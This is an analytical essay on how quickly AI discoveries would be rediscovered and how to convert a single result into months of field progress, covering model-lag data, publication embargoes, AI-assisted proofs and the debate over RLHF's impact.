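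Cottier also gives one of the few direct guesses at a replacement delay in AI. If OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3 or the work on scaling behind it, he thinks another organization would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% chance that it would have taken between one and 18 months. He doesn't think multiple discovery played much part in how GPT-3-like models spread, so the guess isn't based on an observed pair of independent discoveries. His six months for a discovery without OpenAI's demonstration is close to the seven months DeepMind took to train a better model with it. But training a model better than GPT-3 takes more work than discovering how well such models scale, and Cottier's range is wide.

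The seven-month gap is also less reliable than it looks, because it runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. Their publication dates are 19 months apart. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher about nine months sooner, which would have made the gap between publications about 14 months.

| Dates compared | GPT-3 | Gopher | Gap |
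|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to completion | May 2020 | December 2020 | 7 months |
| When each paper could have been ready | January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months |
| Publication to publication | May 2020 | December 2021 | 19 months |

### How far models trail one another now

Companies now overtake one another faster than they did in the days of GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

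For each day, Epoch measures the lag by taking the best open model available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If Epoch requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that the true lag may be longer, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of more recent findings, lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven for judging photographs of half-built furniture.

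The leading model changes more often. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

A lead often ended because the same company released a better model, so the seven-week figure doesn't mean that any company's discovery puts it seven weeks ahead of its rivals. Three of the six longest leads ended when one OpenAI model overtook another: o1 passed o1-mini, GPT-5 passed o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro scored only half a point higher than GPT-5, well within the margin of error, and Epoch notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only significant differences.

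The gap between two companies' models isn't the same as the gap between their discoveries, because a model's score depends on dozens of ideas, as well as the data, the chips and when the company chose to release it. Suppose one company's model relies on five tricks. A rival has found three of them and has two others that work just as well, but its model trails by four months because it has fewer chips. The replacement delay is about zero for the three shared tricks and could be ten years for the other two, since the rival never needed them.

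The lag can also be longer than the time an idea takes to spread. A company may learn a technique from a preprint within a week, then need months to train and test a model that uses it. And a company can catch up on the index without rediscovering anything, by using published methods or training on a stronger model's answers.

If one idea were essential to progress and nobody else could find it or work around it, the company that had it should pull steadily ahead. No model since GPT-4 has led the index by even 100 days, so either such ideas are rare or they leak quickly. This evidence doesn't cover unreleased models, which aren't on the index.

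### When companies delay publication

On 1 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that certain papers face a six-month embargo and that several people must approve them. The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which also quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocks some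 papers altogether. These accounts all repeat the *Financial Times* story, but that story had several inside sources.

An embargo can reverse the apparent order of two discoveries. Suppose a company finds a training method in January, spends a month writing it up and then waits six months, so the paper appears in August. A university team finds the same method in April and publishes in May. The university publishes three months before the company, even though it found the method three months later. If the company decides in May to stop waiting, the two papers may come out in the same week, and the discoveries will seem simultaneous.

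Secrecy also increases the number of twins, because rivals keep working on problems that somebody has already solved. In a field with a mean replacement delay of two years, if every team publishes a month after its discovery, 4% of discoveries are duplicated and the recorded pairs are about two weeks apart. If every team waits another six months, 25% are duplicated and the pairs are more than three months apart. A historian might wrongly conclude from the extra twins that researchers had become easier to replace, or from the longer gaps that they had become harder to replace.

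This only works if the company eventually publishes. If it never does, and a university team later finds the same method, the public record lists only the university team as the discoverer. The methods companies guard most closely are likely to be commercially valuable ones that many rivals are looking for. The missing duplicates may therefore be concentrated among the results whose delays most affect the pace of AI.

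### When AI systems do the research

In 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography to a preprint server 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which aims to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two versions that can both be read once the key is known. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote one paper, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of two University of California campuses, wrote the other. Both papers credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system.

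Ragavan had the system work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai ran the same model inside software, built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that helps AI models propose and criticize solutions. The two teams didn't know about each other's work. But Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and they had put it to the same model, so their discoveries were hardly as independent as Kantorovich's and Dantzig's. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered having seen the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year, so the new part was the proof that it was secure enough.

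The three-hour gap doesn't show that AI shortens gaps, because a long gap wasn't possible in this case. Ragavan said the idea was only about two weeks old, so if either team had been a few weeks slower, it would have read the other's paper and stopped.

The history of the problem is better evidence. Broadbent and a student had set out its modern version in 2019, and Ragavan himself had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. Then two teams solved it within about two weeks of hearing it posed again. Neither paper had been peer reviewed, though Broadbent and another specialist found the results convincing. The rate of discovery seems to have jumped when the new model arrived, so assuming a constant rate would mislead here too. An estimate of the delay based on the years of failure would have been several years, when the true figure was by then only weeks.

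Once a widely available model can solve a problem, the replacement delay for any one user is roughly the time until somebody else asks the model and gets a correct answer. If ten people a year ask and half of them succeed, the mean delay is about ten weeks. If only one person a decade asks, the mean delay at the same success rate is twenty years. Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it", which suggests very short delays for problems that people discuss at conferences. A better model makes less difference for questions that nobody has thought to ask.

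Without GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, both teams would have had to wait for another system that could produce the result. We would learn more about the length of that wait from a case in which rival companies' systems reached the same result separately, since two copies of one model have the same training and are likely to try the same things.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of AI copies duplicating each other's work. A group of agents was rebuilding libexpat, a program library that reads XML files, and could see one another's finished work and shared notes. Two agents added the same feature in nearly identical code, down to a helper function with the same name, before either could see the other's attempt. One then posted a note claiming the next piece of work, but the other did it too. They had built two features twice in 13 minutes, and neither second version improved the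 best score. The existing library defined what they had to build, so this was duplicated engineering more than duplicated discovery. But it does show that announcing a result won't prevent duplication if nobody reads the announcement in time.

AI systems seem much less likely to duplicate human researchers' work than other human researchers are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals from AI agents, which could read papers up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals tended to differ from the human papers in the specific mechanism they chose. They also repeated the approaches and research plans of earlier papers much less often than the human papers did, though the two groups were much closer in their choice of problems and their reasons for studying them. Some of the difference arises because human teams often continue their own work from one year to the next.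 The proposals all came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and nobody had carried them out, so we can't tell how many would have led to the same results by another route.

Published papers also show signs of becoming more alike. *More of the same?* (2026) examines eight fields, including machine learning, and reports 139 pairs of papers in 2025 with passages expressing the same scientific idea, more than five times the 2015–2020 average of about 26 pairs a year. Most of the matching papers didn't cite each other's passages as a source, which is as consistent with unacknowledged copying as with independent discovery. Two authors could also have got the same suggestion from the same chatbot, in which case either author would have been easy to replace, but the chatbot may not have been.

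## Converting gaps into months for a single AI result

Suppose a safety team finds a cheaper way to train AI models and wants to know how far publishing it would advance the field. The team can choose a class of comparable discoveries, estimate their rediscovery rate, and work out the replacement delay. It then estimates how large an advance the method is and combines that with the delay.

### From a comparable class to a delay

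The team should choose the class by what people could see before the discovery, such as how many groups were working on the problem. If it chooses by how well the idea turned out, it will compare its result with famous discoveries, which had more rivals than most.

Clancy projects how many dropped ideas would still be undiscovered after twenty years. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge would survive the loss of any one discoverer, but that many of the ideas that build on it would develop differently.

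The table sets the projection beside his estimate from patents and an imaginary AI problem that many laboratories are working on.

| Class | Chance of rediscovery in a year | Still unfound after 1 year | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Typical papers | 2–3% | 97–98% | 54–67% |
| Important papers | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Crowded AI problem, with a mean delay of 4 months | 95% | 5% | 0% |

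Clancy's classes differ greatly over twenty years, but AI developers mostly care about the next year or two. After one year, at least 90% of the ideas in each of his three classes are still undiscovered, compared with 5% for the crowded AI problem. The team therefore needs to decide whether its idea belongs with the crowded problems, and can worry less about whether the yearly chance of discovery is otherwise 2% or 10%.

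Some AI problems seem to be crowded. Ben Cottier guessed that another organization would have made one of GPT-3's main discoveries in about six months, and two Chinese companies published similar reasoning recipes on the same day. But large companies could already see that those problems mattered, and a capable community can leave other problems alone for a long time. Clancy repeats a 1990 story about the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America he thought might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians, it turned out, had done a lot of work on such problems.

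### Why an average delay misleads

A field can contain both kinds of problem. Suppose 90% of its ideas have a mean replacement delay of 4 months and the other 10% have a mean of 120 months. The overall mean is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 120 = 15.6 months.

The slow tenth of the ideas accounts for 12 of those months. The median delay is only about 3.2 months, and 89% of the ideas have a delay shorter than the mean.

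The constant-rate formula doesn't recover the true mean here, because most duplicates come from the crowded ideas. With a one-month disclosure window, 20% of discoveries would have a duplicate, and the formula would give a mean delay of 4.5 months. With a twelve-month window, 86% would have one, and the formula would give 6 months. Estimates from AI's short windows therefore mostly reflect its crowded problems.

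The team can learn something from how long its idea has gone undiscovered. In this imaginary field, two thirds of the ideas that nobody has found after a year belong to the slow group, and the average remaining wait is almost seven years. So if the team's idea would have worked as well with last year's models and chips, and many people had a reason to look for it, the team should expect a longer wait than for an idea that became possible last week.

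### How large AI advances have been

Researchers usually express the size of an algorithmic advance as a compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its gain is 2. To convert a gain into months, we compare it with how much the field ordinarily gains in a year:

size in months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly gain).

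In a field that improves fourfold a year, a gain of 2 is worth six months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. For Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for how much text to train a model of a given size on, they calculated a factor of 2 to 4, which is 8 to 16 months of progress at their rate.

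But the field also progresses by buying more chips. Ho and his coauthors cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months. Better methods and more chips together gave the field a factor of about 11 a year. At that rate, the transformer was worth about ten months of progress and Chinchilla scaling between three and seven. These shorter figures are the right measure of how far a result moves the field, because the field can reach a given level of capability through either better methods or more chips.

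Most advances are much smaller. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with one component changed at a time and measured how much extra compute the older version needed. Most of the innovations they reviewed had a gain below 1.5, and a handful had gains near or above 2. A gain of 1.5 is equivalent to about two months of progress at the field's combined pace.

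The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. The actual improvement was 7.9-fold, about a third less on a logarithmic scale. A team that measures its trick on an old baseline will therefore tend to overestimate what it adds to a modern system.

The transformer was an exception because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain over the LSTM of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the progress in their reconstruction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that such estimates extrapolate from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude, so the 352 could be far off. The claim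 that the gain grew with scale is better supported, because it also grew within the experiments.

For a more recent advance, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training, on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several models and tests, the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. In one family of models, roughly half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which costs money with each use. On about a tenth of the benchmarks, reasoning models did no better.

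The number of months also depends on how fast we think the field ordinarily improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. In its later review, which includes progress after a model's initial training, Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data bring a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Leaving aside growth in compute, a tenfold gain would equal 40 months of progress if the field improves twofold a year, and 7 months if it improves 50-fold.

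The table converts several gains into months at two speeds, both of which include a fourfold yearly growth in compute.

| Advance | Gain | Months, if software improves 2.8-fold a year | Months, if software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical component (Gundlach and colleagues) | up to 1.5 | up to 2.0 | up to 1.3 |
| Chinchilla scaling at 2023 compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
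| Transformer (Ho and colleagues) | 7.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Reasoning training (Epoch AI) | about 10 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Transformer at 2023 compute (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 | 29 | 19 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher rate, but for catch-up progress. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability, even if another model got there long before. This rate is relevant to how quickly smaller developers can follow the leaders, but we shouldn't use it to convert an advance at the frontier into months.

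Not all of this progress comes from discoveries that someone could publish in a paper. Epoch AI thinks much of it comes from better training data, on which companies spend billions of dollars. If so, a single discovery usually accounts for a small part of a year's progress.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the total progress comes from a few exceptional results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a review of older fields, including chess programs and physics simulations, where improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Gundlach and his coauthors see long periods of small refinements with an occasional large change of design. In either case, a typical result is worth a couple of months or less.

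### Combining the size with the delay

Suppose the field progresses steadily, and a result adds a one-off gain when somebody first finds it. We measure capability in months of ordinary progress, starting from zero on the day the team publishes. Let *s* be the size of the gain and *d* the replacement delay.

With the team's result, the field's level after *t* months is *t* + *s*. Without it, the level is *t* until month *d*, when somebody else finds the same thing, and *t* + *s* from then on. After month *d* the two histories are identical. For any level *x* up to *s* + *d*,

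field advance = the smallest of *x*, *s*, *d* and *s* + *d* − *x*.

The field advance can therefore never exceed *s* or *d*, whichever is smaller, and it is zero for every level above *s* + *d*.

For example, take an advance worth two months that somebody else would have found four months later. The field reaches level 3 after one month instead of three, so the field advance is two months. It reaches level 5 after three months instead of four, because the rediscovery would have lifted it from level 4 to level 6 at once, so the field advance at level 5 is one month. The field reaches level 6 after four months in either case, and the team makes no difference to when it reaches later levels.

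If the advance is worth 24 months and the delay is still four months, the field advance is at most four months, because others would have made the same progress by then anyway. If the advance is worth one month and nobody else would find it for 33 years, the field advance is at most one month, though it lasts for most of those 33 years.

When an advance is small, the delay before rediscovery hardly matters unless it is very short. For a result worth two months, the mean delay is under two months only if the chance of rediscovery within a year is above 99.7%. The typical component in the table therefore has a limit of about two months, whether its yearly chance of rediscovery is 2% or 10%. A safety team with a result of that size would learn more by measuring the gain carefully than by estimating how many rivals it has.

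For a larger advance, we should calculate the limit for each possible delay and then average the results. In the field where 90% of ideas have a mean delay of 4 months and 10% have a mean delay of 120 months, the average limit for an advance worth 6 months is 3.4 months. Using the overall mean delay of 15.6 months instead would give a limit of 6 months, almost twice as much.

### When the limit fails

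The limit assumes that later work does not have to wait for the result. If all later work has to wait, the field makes no progress until somebody else finds the result, and it stays behind permanently by the whole delay. If a tenth of later progress has to wait, the field stays behind permanently by a tenth of the delay.

| Size | Delay | Greatest field advance if nothing waits | Lasting field advance if a tenth of later progress waits | Lasting field advance if all of it waits |
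|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months | 0.4 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 4 months | 0.4 months | 4 months |
| 1 month | 33 years | 1 month | 40 months | 33 years |

The result worth one month becomes the most important of the three if even a tenth of later progress depends on it. It is hard to believe that this much progress would depend on it for 33 years, because researchers who are stuck for that long usually find a way around. The relevant delay is the time until someone finds either the same result or a substitute that later work can build on, which could be much shorter than 33 years.

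Some results may also speed up later progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If reasoning training caused all of it, delaying that training by four months would have left the field about 2.3 points lower, and so permanently almost two months behind at the faster pace. But companies were changing many other things at the time, so the effect of this one discovery was probably smaller.

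Because of the acceleration, an advance worth 8 index points now equals a little over six months of ordinary progress, whereas before April 2024 it equaled a year.

A result may also have no immediate value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capability only if developers have enough training compute. If a team finds such an algorithm three years before anyone has the chips for it, and somebody else would have found it two years later, the field advance is zero, however large the eventual gain. Such an algorithm can look useless in small tests, and Gundlach and his coauthors think it might even do worse than existing methods until developers scale it up.

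The limit also leaves out how other people respond to the result. Rivals who read the paper can stop looking for the same trick and work on something else, which adds a little to the field advance. An impressive result can also persuade investors to put more money into AI, which may speed up unrelated work. The longest public argument about the effect of a single piece of safety research centers on that possibility.

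### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop RLHF as a first step toward controlling more capable systems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

Christiano (2023), one of those researchers, defended the work in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. He thought this might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

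Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that at least half of its effect was due to RLHF. Christiano called this unreasonable at first. Habryka explained that he was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, and Christiano replied that he would probably accept an increase of 2–5%.

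They ended up with estimates that differ by less than it first appears, because they were estimating different things.

| Whose estimate | Cause | Time by which powerful AI comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Calculated from Habryka's figures | The part of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | At least 4–8 weeks |

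Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after a report that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

Much of the remaining difference is about the effect of extra investment. If progress were proportional to investment, an extra 2–5% for one year would save 1–2.5 weeks. Christiano expected a one-year increase to save less than a week. Habryka thought this money would go more directly toward building powerful AI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a much more intense race between Google and Microsoft.

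We also need to know how long the extra investment would have taken to arrive without ChatGPT. Christiano argued that people had underestimated language models and would have noticed their mistake at the latest when GPT-4 was released, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the investment would otherwise have started then, ChatGPT brought forward about 30% of a year's increase. This comes to one to four weeks with Habryka's multiplier, or two to five days without it. The calculation is crude, and its result would be too low if the early start made the race permanently faster.

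### How soon someone else would have used human feedback

Habryka's main evidence for a long replacement delay was that no other leading laboratory had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He put that period at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years from GPT-3's publication, which strengthens his point.

But this is not evidence about rediscovery, because Christiano and his colleagues had published their first results in 2017, so nobody needed to discover the method again. The other laboratories may have left it alone because they didn't think it was worth the trouble until they saw ChatGPT.

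It is also hard to find anyone who worked independently of the original team. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's early work on human feedback for language models, later moved to DeepMind. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and said he would be more impressed by teams in organizations with no connection to the original team.

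Companies could also have used a substitute for RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. He had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on highly rated answers without RLHF, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Other commenters found ChatGPT clearly better than the older model. The comparison can't show how much RLHF contributed, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

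In February 2023 Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's new chatbot, as a better test. An outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it by imitation instead of RLHF, and Habryka considered the result too badly behaved to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since some earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. One participant guessed that RLHF makes only a modest difference to how good a model's good answers are, but a larger one to how often it gives bad ones. If that was right, imitation could have replaced RLHF for a hobbyist who can ignore a bad answer, but not for a company worried about its reputation.

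The compute-based sizes help little with RLHF, because they measure how much less compute a developer needs for the same score, and RLHF made models easier to use. RLHF's value also depended on scale. Christiano helped build an early version with an LSTM language model in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to expand. Epoch AI thinks RLHF would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A discovery in 2017 could therefore have been years ahead of anyone else's and still have done little to speed up the field, because the models that could benefit from it didn't exist yet.

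One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. The time it would have taken others to develop RLHF limits the benefits of his work as well as the harms. If RLHF would have arrived six months later without its safety-minded developers, they gave companies a six-month head start, but they also gave safety researchers only six extra months to study its failures.

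### Whether safety researchers' ideas are crowded or neglected

Christiano expects safety research to contribute little to AI progress overall, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each additional person working on the same problem adds less than the one before. He also thinks that as RLHF became more commercially valuable, someone became more certain to develop it. In that view, safety research that is useful for building products probably addresses a problem that many other people are working on.

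The opposite case is that safety researchers ask questions other people don't, so they are more likely to find the unpromising-looking ideas that Clancy expects to have the longest delays. Habryka also recalled that people who worked on RLHF had told him it probably wouldn't have happened without them. They couldn't reasonably take credit for RLHF and also dismiss its commercial effects because someone else would have developed it.

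Both sides can be right about different parts of one project. Suppose a team builds a tool for inspecting neural networks that nobody else would have built for five years, and while testing it, they notice a way to cut training costs by a fifth. Every large laboratory pays people to look for savings like that. The team should count five years for the safety benefit and perhaps a few months for the cheaper training.

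The limit also makes this disagreement less important for ordinary results. The field advance from the cheaper training method is at most the short delay if the problem is crowded, and at most the size of the result if nobody else is looking for it. Cutting costs by a fifth is a 1.25-fold gain, or about one month at the slower of the two speeds in the table. The field advance would be large only if the result were both large and neglected, or if a good deal of later work depended on it.

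Results like that are rare, and safety researchers don't seem to have produced more than their share. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the transformer came from language researchers at Google and the idea of training it on large amounts of text came from Alec Radford at OpenAI, neither connected to safety work.

This calculation is for one team, and adding up the results for many teams doesn't give the effect of a whole community. Suppose two safety teams would find the same large advance four months apart, and nobody else would find it for ten years. If one team doesn't work on it, the field waits at most four months longer, but if neither does, the field waits ten years. A single researcher at OpenAI in 2017 could reasonably have thought that a colleague would soon develop RLHF without him, but the safety community as a whole couldn't have relied on the same argument.
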